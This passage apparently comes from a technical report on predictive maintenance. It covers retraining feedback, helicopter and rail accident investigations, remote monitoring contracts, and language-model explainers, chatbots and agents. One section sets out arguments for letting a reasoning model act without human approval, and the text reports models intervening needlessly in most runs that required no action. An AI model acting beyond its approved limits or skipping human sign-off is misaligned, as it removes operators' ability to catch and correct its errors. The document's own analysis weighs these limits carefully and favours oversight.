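Developers may use the operator's decisions to retrain the model. If technicians replace a bearing early on the model's advice, nobody learns when the bearing would have failed. A developer who sees "bearing replaced" in the work order and labels the case "fault" will train the model as if its advice had been confirmed.

The gas-turbine software that Zhu and colleagues describe is vulnerable to this problem because both its original labels and the corrections it learns from record engineers' decisions, not what later happened to the parts. The model therefore learns to imitate the engineers, including their mistakes. Zhu and colleagues did not test how corrections affect the model over time.

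The system's cautious 30% threshold for scrapping a part could make the problem worse. Suppose engineers have judged 100 similar parts and scrapped 38. Because 38% is above the threshold, the system recommends scrapping the next 100. If the engineers accept and developers add those decisions to the training data, 138 of the 200 cases are labelled "scrap". The model's probability rises from 38% to 69%, although nobody has learned anything new about the parts.

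When operators defer an alert, the component keeps running, which provides some of the missing outcomes. However, operators defer the alerts that look least serious to them, so a low failure rate among deferred alerts doesn't show that the other alerts were false. An operator's correction may also be wrong.

Developers can reduce these problems by storing the recommendation, the decision and the physical finding separately. Technicians should examine each part they remove and record its condition. If a part was removed before it failed, the correct entry is "had not failed by this date", which statisticians call a censored observation. Inspecting a random sample of machines that the model classifies as healthy would reveal some of the faults it misses. Herrmann adds that a human expert may need to approve changes from retraining before they take effect.

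### A completed override record

In this invented example, the model recommends cleaning a waterbox the day after a technician replaced a thermometer. The operator can't approve deferring the cleaning alone because another pump on the unit already has a deferral.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Circulating water pump 3 |
| Recommendation | 1 June, 08:00: waterbox fouling, clean before the limit. Forecast 30 days, interval 21–39. Model version 4.2 |
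| Evidence used | Temperature difference 3 °F below its limit, rising 0.1 °F a day before a sudden jump on 31 May. All three models use the same thermometer |
| Override | Deferral of this cleaning only. Alerts for other pumps unchanged |
| Reason | New outlet thermometer fitted on 31 May. Inlet pressure normal by hand |
| Evidence against the override | Some fouled pumps also have normal inlet pressure |
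| Authorised by | Operator, 1 June, 10:30 |
| Second approver | System engineer, 1 June, 14:10, after checking the readings independently |
| Other deferrals | Pump 5, until 3 June. Control room confirms the unit can run without both pumps |
| Interim monitoring | Inlet pressure by hand every shift |
| Stop condition | Inlet pressure above normal, or temperature difference up another 1 °F |
| Expiry | 5 June, 18:00. One extension possible, to 9 June. Cleaning arrangements must start by 12 June |
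| If nobody acts by expiry | Shift manager notified and cleaning order restored |
| Finding | 3 June: thermometer reads 1.8 °F too high. Replaced |
| Result | Corrected temperature difference is 4.6 °F below the limit. New forecast 46 days. Deferral closed and cleaning rescheduled |
| Use in training | Label as "sensor fault, confirmed". Do not label as "healthy", because nobody opened the waterbox |

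## Keeping operators informed when the analysis is done remotely

Operators can reject only the recommendations they receive. Oldfield and colleagues warn that when the analysis happens away from the equipment, a model may make a wrong decision because it lacks local context, and the operator may never find out. They are less concerned about wind turbines. Few people are near each turbine and there are many turbines, so some errors may be acceptable if maintenance improves across the fleet. That reasoning does not extend to a helicopter gearbox or a submarine, where one error can kill everyone on board.

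### Where errors can stay hidden

Remote analytics means analysing equipment data away from the site, often at the manufacturer or a central monitoring team. The team may belong to the same company. PSEG, the owner of Salem, has its own monitoring and diagnostic centre, whose staff helped Walker and colleagues with VIPER. For a circulating water pump, an error could enter at any of these steps:

| Step | Possible error | What the operator sees |
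|---|---|---|
| Data leave the site | The link fails, or a file arrives incomplete | No alerts |
| Software compares the data with a limit | The supplier has raised the limit to reduce false alarms at other plants | No alert, or a late one |
| Software or an analyst ranks the alert | A real fault is classed as minor or suppressed as a duplicate | Nothing, or a line in a weekly summary |
| The supplier updates the model | The new version takes a signal from the wrong sensor | New advice, or none, with no change in the pump |
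| An analyst interprets the alert | The analyst doesn't know that a technician replaced the thermometer yesterday | Advice that is wrong for this pump |
| The centre sends its advice | The message doesn't identify the component or procedure it refers to | Advice that seems to fit but answers a different question |

The first three errors are the hardest to notice because the operator sees what a healthy pump would produce, which is silence.

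Official investigations of three accidents show most of these errors in practice. The equipment relied on magnets, temperature and vibration sensors, and fixed limits rather than machine learning, and people made the decisions. But warnings from a machine-learning model would follow the same route.

### The Super Puma gearbox, 2009

On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter, G-REDL, broke up over the North Sea. The rotor separated and all 16 people on board died. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), written for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), attributes the failure to a fatigue crack in a gear in the epicyclic module, the upper part of the gearbox.

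Magnetic detectors in the gearbox catch metal particles from damaged parts. On 24 March, the helicopter's monitoring system recorded 667 warnings from the epicyclic detector, but the computer on the ground displayed none. The data card had not closed down properly, possibly because it was full. In that state, the software still copied all the data but showed no alerts and printed no health report. One of the few clues was that the flights' start and end times were identical. Bond, the helicopter company, had seen the card problem before but did not know it hid alerts.

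The next day an alert did appear, and an engineer found a particle nearly 3 mm long on the detector. Bond made plans to replace the gearbox. But the ground software also showed an abnormal vibration trend in a different gear, which later proved to be a software error. Jarvis and Sleight think that if the engineers had found only the particle, they would probably have followed the maintenance manual. Because the problem looked complex, the engineers phoned the manufacturer.

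Bond's engineer recalled saying that the particle came from the epicyclic module, but the manufacturer's monitoring specialist understood that several particles had come from the main module below it. The monitoring specialist passed this on to a gearbox specialist, who never spoke to Bond's engineers. Nobody used the manufacturer's standard form for such queries. In its email, the manufacturer recommended a procedure for identifying particles and said that if nothing abnormal turned up, there was "no need to ground the aircraft".

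The manufacturer believed the engineers had already followed the manual, while the engineers believed the email listed everything they had to do. The manual required removing the epicyclic module to look for more particles on the magnets inside, but because of this misunderstanding, nobody did. The engineers mistook the particle for harmless plating, and Bond cancelled the gearbox replacement. Extra checks over the following days found nothing. The gearbox failed 36 flying hours after the engineer found the particle.

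Bond's engineers had the evidence, authority and qualifications to decide without the manufacturer, and they had identified a replacement gearbox. The remote advice seems to have taken the place of a local procedure that might have worked, though Jarvis and Sleight say only that opening the module could possibly have revealed more particles.

The investigation also found a software error. In 2007 the manufacturer had introduced a change that moved one vibration sensor to another part of the gearbox, but it updated only some of the software, so the analysis of one set of bearings used vibration from the wrong place. The error did not cause the accident, because these bearings did not belong to the gear that failed, but it shows how long an invalid "healthy" result can go unnoticed.

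The report makes 17 recommendations, mostly about the gearbox and detecting damage in it. One is for a cockpit warning when the epicyclic detector catches a particle. Bond changed its procedures so that staff must confirm every technical phone call in writing, with the findings, the work already done and the relevant manual references.

### The S-92 tail rotor, 2016

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter, G-WNSR, lost tail rotor control about 4 feet above a North Sea platform. It landed heavily, turned through 187° and stopped near the edge. None of the 11 people on board was hurt. According to the AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), the helicopter would most likely have come down in the sea out of control if the failure had happened earlier in the flight.

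Vibration data showed a problem with a tail rotor bearing the day before it failed. The last reading that day was just over 17, against an alert limit of 1.75. An engineer in Aberdeen looked at the graph that night, but the tool did not flag readings above the limit. It also scaled the graph to fit 82 days of data, which squeezed the high readings into the right-hand edge.

The engineer noticed that the line marking the limit was unusually low. He and a colleague tried to zoom in, but this tool zoomed only if the user dragged the mouse down and to the right, while the main program also accepted a drag up and to the right. When nothing happened, they suspected a software glitch. The engineer meant to tell his supervisor before releasing the helicopter, but forgot.

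The data also went automatically to a support team in Norway at the same helicopter company, CHC. The team reviewed them the next morning and recognised the high readings, which the local engineers had not, but it didn't phone Aberdeen until 13:11, more than four hours after the accident. Technical support was available that night, but the procedure was to contact Norway about an alert, and the engineers didn't think they had one.

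Even a perfect review might have come too late if the download had been timed differently. The bearing failed about four flying hours after the first high reading, but CHC allowed up to five flying hours between downloads, so the bearing could have failed about an hour before the next download. UK guidance allowed 25 hours between downloads. The AAIB cites two earlier helicopter failures that gave less than five flying hours' warning.

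The pilots could not see the data. On the morning of the accident, the system took 12 measurements on the way to the first platform, and the last nine were over the limit. When the helicopter swung 45° to the right on take-off from that platform, the crew landed again, tested the controls and blamed the wind.

The limit also depended on the software. The manufacturer had raised it from 1.75 to 2.5 for users of a newer program, because of false alerts, and lowered it again after the accident. The difference did not affect G-WNSR, whose reading of 17 was far above both limits. But before the limit was lowered, two companies flying the same type of helicopter could have received different warnings from the same vibration. The lower limit can also lead companies to remove bearings that show no unusual wear. After the accident, companies removed 19 of these bearing assemblies, 10 of them because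 of readings above 1.75, and only one of the 19 bearings showed unusual wear.

The AAIB recommended that software analyse such data almost immediately and that crews be able to see any reading over the limit, at least before take-off and after landing. EASA decided against requiring this, for reasons given in the AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, a record of the responses updated in January 2026. EASA's rulemaking group, which included all the manufacturers of large helicopters, considered the requirement unjustified and potentially counterproductive. EASA's main concern was that an unreliable alert in flight could lead pilots to make a dangerous emergency landing.

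The AAIB rates this response "Not Adequate" because the AAIB had deliberately limited the minimum requirement to helicopters on the ground. The AAIB's argument is more convincing, because a false alert before take-off may strand passengers on a platform but does not force a landing on the sea.

### The East Palestine derailment, 2023

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, and released hazardous chemicals. Thirty-eight of its 149 cars left the track. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a wheel bearing on a hopper car had overheated and failed (*Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*, 2024).

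Railways place detectors beside the track to measure the temperature of passing bearings. The train passed three of them shortly before it derailed. According to Fortune (2024), surveillance video showed fire under a car as the train went through Salem, Ohio. The detector there measured only 103 °F above the air temperature. An NTSB investigator quoted in Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024) said the bearing was actually hotter. Because of the low reading, the system sent only a non-critical alarm, which went to an analyst.

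That analyst was working from home without formal breaks and was the only person watching alerts from all of Norfolk Southern's detectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) reports that the analyst did not see the alert. Even if the analyst had seen it, company rules required no action on a single raised reading. As the train approached East Palestine, the bearing reached more than 250 °F above the air temperature, according to WHYY's *Here’s the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment*. This set off an alarm, but too late to prevent the derailment.

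The train crew could have stopped earlier but had no warning from Salem. Norfolk Southern has since put two analysts on duty and aims to have three. The extra staffing is sensible, but it would not have been enough that night, because a second analyst would have seen the same low reading and followed the same rule.

The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail regulator, also concluded that the company's procedures and inadequate staffing for passing detector information to the crew may have contributed. Progressive Railroading adds that the agency did not regulate most trackside detectors. The NTSB issued 31 new recommendations after its investigation, according to Trains' *NTSB releases final East Palestine report* (2024).

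A rule against acting on one reading is reasonable for slow faults such as fouling, but a bearing can burn through between two detectors, before the second reading. A remote centre that handles many types of equipment should therefore set the waiting time separately for each fault.

### What a better model would have changed

A machine-learning model might have helped most at East Palestine. The bearing's temperature rose from one detector to the next, and a model that compared the readings might have raised the alarm earlier, even though the Salem reading was too low. It would still have needed a rule requiring someone to act on its output.

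Detection had already worked for the S-92, and a more sensitive model is of little use if its output goes unreviewed overnight. The AAIB cites a 2012 study in which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority examined software that compares many vibration measures with the normal pattern for a fleet. The software could detect tail rotor defects, but its warnings were unlikely to come much before the end of the flight preceding the failure. The study concluded that such a system would need to show its result on board after each flight.

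Machine learning could also make some of these errors harder to spot. An engineer can, without help, compare a vibration reading of 17 with a limit of 1.75. But if a remote model produces a fault score from 40 signals, the engineer depends on the centre for both the score and its explanation.

### Why companies use remote centres

The S-92 case also supports the use of remote centres, since the Norwegian team found in the data what two engineers in Aberdeen had missed. Few sites can employ a specialist in every type of gearbox, pump and bearing, but one centre can serve many sites.

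Analysts at a centre also see more faults. Safran, which makes aircraft landing gear, has launched a monitoring service called FleetLife. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, Safran developed it over two years with data from 10 airlines. Two French airlines, French Bee and Air Caraïbes, have chosen it for the landing gear of their 13 Airbus A350s. Safran's specialists will monitor the equipment and recommend maintenance.

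Suppose a landing-gear fault occurs once in 200 aircraft-years. An airline with 13 aircraft would see it about once in 15 years, while a manufacturer monitoring 1,000 aircraft would see it five times a year. The manufacturer can learn the early signs and warn an airline that has never had the fault. It can also notice when one aircraft behaves differently from the rest, which is hard to judge in a fleet of 13.

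Comparison across a fleet can mislead when one site is unusual. If most plants draw their cooling water from a clean reservoir, a fleet-wide limit for fouling may be wrong for Salem, where grass comes down the river. The centre may also have a commercial interest in its advice. A manufacturer has a reason to recommend replacement if it earns money from spare parts, or to keep the machine running if it has guaranteed availability. The operator should know which arrangement applies.

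### Alerts that create work orders

Some companies try to prevent missed alerts by connecting the model directly to the maintenance system. In *Closing the Insight-to-Action Gap*, Agrawal, head of data science at the aluminium company Novelis, argues that predictive maintenance fails mainly because of a broken handover between detection and response, not because models are inaccurate. Agrawal describes a system in which a severe alert automatically creates a work order with the sensor values and the logic behind the alert, so the technician arrives with some idea of what to look for. Less severe alerts go to a dashboard and sometimes to an engineer by email or message.

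This removes the wait for an engineer to read the alert, interpret it and write the order. The system also keeps a record linking each alert to the work that followed. Agrawal reports that unplanned downtime fell substantially at one deployment but gives no figures.

The delay that the system removes is also the time in which someone could notice a mistake. The three accidents suggest that the effect would vary:

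- **S-92:** An automatic order would probably have kept the helicopter on the ground, because the reading was far over the limit and the human review was the step that failed.
- **East Palestine:** It would probably have made no difference, because the low reading made the alert non-critical.
- **Super Puma:** It could have sent technicians to the wrong job. The alert on 25 March referred to a work card for faults in the detection system, not to the procedure for a damaged gearbox. The manufacturer changed the reference in 2010.

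The need for human approval also depends on the kind of work. In the earlier example, 199 of the 244 alerts were false, yet inspecting after every alert was still worthwhile. If each alert had led to a bearing replacement instead, technicians would have replaced 199 sound bearings, with a chance of introducing a fault each time. It is therefore reasonable to let software order low-risk inspections. A person should approve any work that involves opening the machine or taking it out of service, unless waiting would be more dangerous. Software should never cancel or postpone scheduled work by itself, because if it missed a fault, it could cancel or delay the inspection that might have found it.

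Agrawal limits automatic orders to alerts with high severity and confidence, because too many orders would create a backlog and destroy trust. This is good advice, but the software itself assigns the severity, so someone still has to regularly check the alerts it ranks as minor.

### What people notice by chance

Remote monitoring often means fewer visits to the equipment. Walker and colleagues expect predictive maintenance to automate some manual checks at nuclear plants without compromising safety. Whether safety is compromised depends partly on what people used to find while they were checking something else.

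A technician who measures the inlet pressure of a circulating water pump by hand may also see oil on the floor, smell hot insulation or hear a rattle. A new pressure sensor would take the reading more often and probably more accurately, but it would not detect these other signs. If the plant then cancels the technician's round, it also stops looking for oil leaks, without anyone having decided that it should.

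Helicopter maintenance shows the value of such checks. In June 2022, staff at Norwich Airport found a failed tail rotor bearing on a Leonardo AW139 because they saw wear on its cover during a post-flight check. The AAIB concluded that continued flying would likely have led to a loss of tail rotor control. On the S-92 in 2016, a passenger in the back row heard or felt a knock several times during the last flight. The pilots had just seen the helicopter swing unexpectedly, and might have connected the knock with the swing if they had known about it.

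Before a plant cancels an inspection round, it should spend several months recording the problems that technicians found and no sensor had detected. If technicians found six leaks on 200 rounds and the new sensors would have detected one, the plant would need another way to find the other five. A shorter weekly round may be enough. The report form should have space for anything unusual, because technicians are less likely to mention a smell if the form only has a box for the pressure reading.

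### Requirements for the remote centre

Much of this has to go into the contract, because the operator cannot give orders to a supplier's analysts. For the circulating water pump, the requirements might be as follows, with numbers that each plant would adjust:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Local access to raw data | The operator can open every signal the centre uses, with its units and limits, even if the outside link is down. |
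| Suppressed alerts | The site display lists every alert that software or an analyst suppressed or ranked as minor in the past 30 days, with the reason. |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 14 days' notice of a new model, limit or sensor assignment, and shows which of last year's alerts would have changed. Urgent corrections take effect at once, with notice the same day. |
| Sign that monitoring works | The display shows when the last complete analysis finished. After two missed hourly analyses, it shows "not monitored" and hand readings begin. |
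| Maximum delay | Advice about a fast bearing fault reaches the operator within two hours, at any time of the week. |
| Named decision-maker | Each shift has one named operator who decides and one named analyst who advises, both with deputies. |
| Written advice | The centre confirms every phone call in writing within an hour, and the operator confirms the facts before relying on the advice. |
| Disagreement | Either side can call in a named senior engineer. Until they agree, the plant takes the safer action. |

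Raw data are useful only if the operator can read them. The engineers in Aberdeen had all the data for the S-92 but could not enlarge the graph. The display should therefore show the latest reading next to its limit as numbers, and staff should practise with real examples of high readings.

An indicator that monitoring is working has to cover the whole route to the operator. A status light for the network connection would not have revealed the Super Puma's problem, because the data arrived and only the alerts were missing. European certification guidance for new vibration-monitoring systems calls for a warning when data are missing or incomplete. A plant can also send a labelled test fault through the system each month and time how long it takes to reach the operator. The developers must keep these tests out of the training data.

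The maximum delay is the sum of every wait along the route:

longest delay = time between uploads + processing time + time until an analyst looks + time to reach the operator.

Suppose data go to the centre every hour and processing takes a few minutes, but analysts work only on weekdays from 08:00 to 17:00. An alert that arrives just after 17:00 on Friday waits 63 hours. This hardly matters for slow fouling, but the bearing fault in the earlier example, which has a P-F interval of 48 hours, could destroy the pump before anyone sees the alert. The plant would need weekend cover at the centre or an alarm that goes straight to the site. Paying for more frequent uploads would shorten the wait by an hour at most.

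Agrawal recommends running the software inside the plant's own network, partly because outside connections need security reviews. This also keeps the alerts available when the outside connection fails. A plant can run the basic alarms on site and still send the data to remote specialists for harder questions.

Written advice needs to state its assumptions. "If nothing abnormal is found, the pump can keep running" could be misunderstood in the same way as the email about the Super Puma. A safer version would be: "You told us that the outboard bearing of pump 3 was 12 °F hotter than usual at 14:00. We assume you have completed the bearing inspection in your manual. If either point is wrong, do not use this advice." The contract should also state that the centre's advice supplements the maintenance manual and never replaces it.

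If the centre recommends work and the operator disagrees, the plant can treat the case as a deferral, with the same approval, expiry date and interim monitoring as any other. If the operator suspects a fault and the centre finds none, the operator can order an inspection, since the centre may lack a reading that only someone at the pump can take.

The person who decides should also hear directly from any expert who disagrees. After the East Palestine derailment, officials burned the vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared a dangerous reaction inside them. According to Salem News, experts from the chemical's manufacturer had advised that no such reaction was taking place, and the NTSB criticised Norfolk Southern for ignoring them. At a plant, a call between the operator, the analyst and the engineer who disagrees would take a few minutes, and a written note of each position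 would let the next shift reopen the question if the readings change.

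## Using language models to explain or make recommendations

Some of the advice that reaches an operator now comes from a language model, software that generates text from patterns in its training data and in whatever documents or images it receives. In maintenance, a language model can do three quite different jobs:

- put another model's diagnosis into words;
- answer questions from manuals and work orders;
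- diagnose faults itself, and sometimes act on them.

If a language model makes an error in wording a diagnosis, the diagnosis itself may still be correct. An error in an answer drawn from documents can send a technician to the wrong procedure. If the model also acts, its errors can affect the equipment directly.

### Putting a diagnosis into words

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, uses a language model only to explain diagnoses and answer questions about them. Its PRO-AID software finds the faults by comparing plant data with physical models of the components. A separate program controls what information the language model receives, so that its explanations are based on PRO-AID's data and models. The laboratory has used PRO-AID in studies with nuclear operators on a full plant simulator.

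This arrangement is sensible, but limiting the inputs doesn't guarantee that the text will match them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) identify two ways an explanation of a chart can go wrong. The chart may misrepresent the diagnostic model, and the text may misrepresent the chart. A language model produces plausible text either way, because its only information about the diagnostic model's calculations comes from the chart.

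If a chart for the invented bearing model shows vibration as the main contributor, a language model could easily write that "wear in the bearing is causing high vibration". That explanation is fluent and technically reasonable, but the chart contains nothing about wear.

In the 2024 VIPER demonstrations, Walker and colleagues gave a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, a LIME chart of the readings behind a "healthy" diagnosis. The model expanded "DT" as "Digital Thermometer" when it described the chart, and as "Decision Tree" when it described VIPER's main screen. In VIPER, DT is the differential temperature across the waterbox, one of the main signs of fouling. An operator who believed the first description might look for one faulty instrument instead of comparing two temperatures.

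The model also contradicted itself when describing the chart. It ranked the motor's inboard bearing temperature as the strongest evidence against "healthy", then ranked the stator temperature as the strongest in the next sentence. On the main screen, it missed one of seven panels and invented another with a search bar. Walker and colleagues acknowledge these two errors, yet write in their summary that the model accurately described all areas of the main screen.

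Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. A plant can also prevent many of them by sending the language model a table of named values with definitions instead of a screenshot full of abbreviations. For routine alerts, the plant may not need a language model. It could fill in the reading, the limit and the time in a fixed sentence, which would avoid references to panels that don't exist.

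### Whether generated explanations help

Truss and colleagues recruited 128 online participants in August 2026 to test chart explanations generated by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Each participant rated seven charts, both with and without an explanation. The charts included SHAP and LIME charts and covered subjects such as credit risk and circuit board defects.

With the explanations, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding improved for all seven charts, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained most. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older model had similar results.

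These are ratings of how people felt. The experiment did not test whether participants understood the charts correctly or could spot a wrong prediction, and Truss and colleagues recommend such tests for high-stakes uses. They also say that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding.

Some of the extra trust may have come from reported accuracy improvements rather than from explanations of the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include any relevant accuracy improvements, so its text for the circuit-board chart included the fact that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That chart had one of the two largest gains in trust. The figure is a reason to trust heatmaps in general, and it would appear even beside a wrong prediction.

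In a plant where most alerts are false, text that raises trust in every alert equally doesn't help the operator tell which ones are real, and it could increase over-reliance.

### Answering questions from documents

A language model that relies only on its training may have no information about a particular plant. Retrieval provides it by searching the plant's documents before the model answers. VIPER splits reports into passages of about three sentences and keeps each work order whole. It converts these texts and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the texts closest to the question, and passes them to the language model along with the question.

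The quality of the answer depends on finding the right document. Walker and colleagues asked a language model what a "CWS" in a nuclear plant is and what its main parts are:

| Document supplied | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | A "Condensate Water System", with a generic list of pumps, valves and tanks |
| Wrong: a text on criticality alarms | A "Criticality Warning System", with detectors, alarms and evacuation training |
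| Correct: a report on the plants' cooling water | The circulating water system, with its pumps, trash racks, screens and condenser |

The wrong document did more damage than no document. Without one, the answer at least concerned pumps and water.

#### A correct quotation from an old work order

Even the right kind of document can mislead. In another demonstration, the question was whether a fish found in the trash racks, which keep debris out of the Salem pumps, had to be reported. The software retrieved three work orders from 2010 and 2011 and answered that Atlantic sturgeon "is not endangered and therefore not reportable", which two of the work orders supported word for word.

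The user had not mentioned sturgeon. The third work order was headed as a four-hour report to the NRC, apparently about a dead endangered animal, but the answer did not address it. The two supporting work orders were also long out of date, because the US government listed the Delaware River's Atlantic sturgeon as endangered in 2012. The answer did helpfully include a warning that the records ended in 2011 and advice to ask a supervisor.

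This was a success by Walker and colleagues' standard, which is that the work orders support the key words. But a maintenance archive contains many statements that were true when they were written, and a retrieval system needs a way to identify which ones a later rule, repair or modification has replaced.

#### Scoring answers against their sources

VIPER also checks its answers automatically. A program breaks the text into small factual claims and tests whether a reference document supports each one:

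factual score = supported claims ÷ all claims.

If the documents support six of eight claims, the score is 0.75. Walker and colleagues tested two ways of judging support against people's judgments. Of the claims that the better method marked as supported, people judged 77% to be supported, so nearly a quarter were marked wrongly. The method found 96% of the claims that people considered supported.

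The method did less well on questions about differences between Salem and Hope Creek. It passed nine of 15 answers, and people judged four of those nine wrong. The score also depends entirely on the reference document. For example, an answer about criticality alarms could score highly against the document on criticality alarms.

VIPER displays the scores as colours. Supported sentences are green, neutral ones are yellow, and sentences that contradict the reference are uncoloured. This seems backwards, because an operator in a hurry will probably assume that uncoloured text is normal. Contradicted sentences should carry the strongest warning, or the software should withhold them.

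#### Asking the same question again

A user can also repeat a question and see whether the answer changes. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, tried this with Idaho National Laboratory's own chatbot because polished answers can convey more confidence than they deserve. They asked in three ways how stiff the alloy Inconel 690 is, and the chatbot answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, all reasonable at room temperature. None of the answers mentioned temperature, although the stiffness falls to about 125 gigapascals at 2,000 °F.

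They also asked how stress affects the time control-room staff take to act. All three answers were that stress slows people down. The answers left out that some kinds of acute stress speed people up and cause more errors, which matters more for safety.

Disagreement between answers is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct, since the same gap in the training data can affect every answer. Automatic comparisons of wording are even less reliable, because "Clean the waterbox today" and "Do not clean the waterbox today" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

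### Evaluations since 2024

Idaho researchers have continued to study VIPER's chatbot. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers for factors that might affect operators' trust in it. They warn that a wrong answer may mislead users who don't recognise it and cause others to stop using the system. They also note that retrieving a lot of material can bury the important message. Experiments on colour-coding were under way at the time.

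The June 2025 conference programme of the American Nuclear Society (ANS) lists a heuristic evaluation by four Idaho researchers of a predictive maintenance chatbot, apparently VIPER's. In a heuristic evaluation, experts compare an interface with accepted design principles. This can reveal a confusing screen, but only a test with operators can show whether they act on wrong answers.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for choosing such tests. It covers four phases of a language model's life: data preparation, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, developers can ask whether they built the model correctly, whether it works for its purpose and how it compares with alternatives. Each question has an automatic test and a human one, making 24 kinds of evaluation in total. A low-risk tool may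 need only some of them.

The framework is most useful for showing where automatic tests are not enough. Idaho is digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors, many of which predate any standard terminology. Experts have to classify the records before software can check them. A plant's old work orders raise a similar problem, because it may take someone who knows the site to realise that two names refer to the same pump.

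GAINE sets no pass marks and leaves the choice of specific tests to later guidance. A plant would still have to decide, for example, how many outdated work orders its chatbot may cite in 100 answers.

### A reasoning model that acts

The evidence for letting a language model act comes from process control. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) put a reasoning model in charge of abnormal situations in a simulated chemical plant. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 with no training for the task. The model had only the information available to a human operator.

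Its powers were narrow. It could change nine control settings within fixed limits, switch on protective control functions that engineers had already built, or run one of four approved procedures, such as cutting production by a quarter. It could also do nothing or order a shutdown. It couldn't move a valve directly. Each decision went through these steps:

1. Software summarised the alarms, the trends and the estimated time until each safety limit.
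2. The model could try out an action on a simulator, which did not include the actual disturbance.
3. The model chose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action.
4. A separate program checked the action's size and timing. For changes to settings or control functions, it also simulated the next six hours and rejected any action likely to shut the plant down when doing nothing would not.
5. After a rejection, the model received the reasons and could revise its proposal once.

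Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. The model kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 runs, while basic control failed in 15. Those 15 are the safety-critical runs in this table:

| Method | Kept within limits (of 15) | Found the cause (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 0 | Does not diagnose |
| Advanced control designed by experts | 15 | Does not diagnose |
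| Fixed table of alarm responses | 15 | 2 |
| Reasoning model | 15 | 15 |

The fixed table kept the plant running as well as the reasoning model did, so the model's advantage was in diagnosis. Even there, the score of 15 is generous, because a run counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right. Its final diagnoses were right less often, and a work order usually has room for only one diagnosis.

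### The case for acting without human approval

Alhazmi's results support a serious argument against requiring a person to approve each action. In one run, an alarm sounded after 2.9 hours and the model's first action took effect three minutes later. Under basic control, the same disturbance shut the plant down at about six hours. An approver who had not responded by then would have been no use. The S-92 and East Palestine accidents show how easily people can be late to act on a warning because they are asleep, overloaded or looking at the wrong graph.

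Approval also helps only if the approver can tell good proposals from bad ones. If a model diagnoses faults better than the person on shift, that person will either approve everything, which only adds delay, or sometimes reject correct advice. A checking program applies the same limits at all hours. When Alhazmi removed the checking program, the model still kept the plant within limits in all 39 runs. On this view, engineers should set the limits carefully beforehand and leave the model to work within them.

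This argument is strong for urgent decisions, and it will get stronger as models improve. But the experiment supports it less well for maintenance.

Alhazmi acknowledges that nobody has measured how well these simulation results carry over to a real plant, and the study did not compare the model with human operators. It also included only 15 safety-critical runs. Even if those runs were independent, a model that failed in 18% of such situations would have a 5% chance of passing them all. The runs were five scenarios, each repeated with three sets of noise, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent runs would be.

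**Known faults.** Engineers had already built protective functions that could handle every safety-critical scenario, and the model had to switch on the right ones. None of the scenarios included an artificially broken sensor. Curtiss-Wright attributes most of its software's alarms to bad instruments, so a maintenance model would often encounter faulty sensors.

A control setting can be changed back, and its effect usually shows within hours. But if technicians replace a working bearing and fit the new one badly, the mistake may not show for months. Alhazmi's checking program has no obvious counterpart for maintenance, because simulating a pump for six hours won't reveal whether someone will tighten a bolt properly.

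The difference is clearest in unnecessary actions. Alhazmi also tested a lower-effort setting and two other models. Across all four versions, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action. Only one intervention led to a shutdown, so this was mostly harmless in the simulator, but in maintenance it would mean repeatedly opening sound machines.

Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a shutdown. In two of them, each action was permitted, but together the actions caused a failure that the checks missed. After a similar failure at a real plant, someone would have to explain why each step was acceptable. Existing maintenance rules put that duty on the company and, in aviation, on the person who signs the release. A company could assign it to the engineer who set the model's limits, but that engineer would need the authority to narrow them and the time to review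 what the model does.

The most defensible rule lets a language model act without approval when a mistake would show quickly and be easy to reverse. The model could request a manual reading or shorten the interval between measurements, but the limits on automatic work orders should still apply to opening a machine or postponing its maintenance. If a fault develops too fast for a person to approve the response, a fixed rule may work as well as a language model.

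### Agents that draft work orders

Maintenance software is starting to include agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out a series of steps. Löwenmark and colleagues designed agents that search a plant's monitoring database to help analysts. IndustryWeek's *Fluke Puts Large Language Models to the Test* describes an update to the maintenance management program eMaint that answers typed questions and helps technicians fill out service forms.

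Drafting work orders is a good early use of language models, because a technician reads each draft before anything happens. But one wrong equipment number can send technicians to a running pump, so a plant should look closely at any success rate a supplier quotes. If an agent fills in the equipment, fault, task, priority and parts, and gets each one right 95% of the time, only 77% of its work orders will be completely right, assuming the errors are independent.

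If success means that an engineer accepted the draft work order, the success rate will rise as engineers stop reading carefully. A better measure compares the order with what technicians found when they did the work. The test should also include cases where no work order is needed, since an agent that always writes one would otherwise score well.

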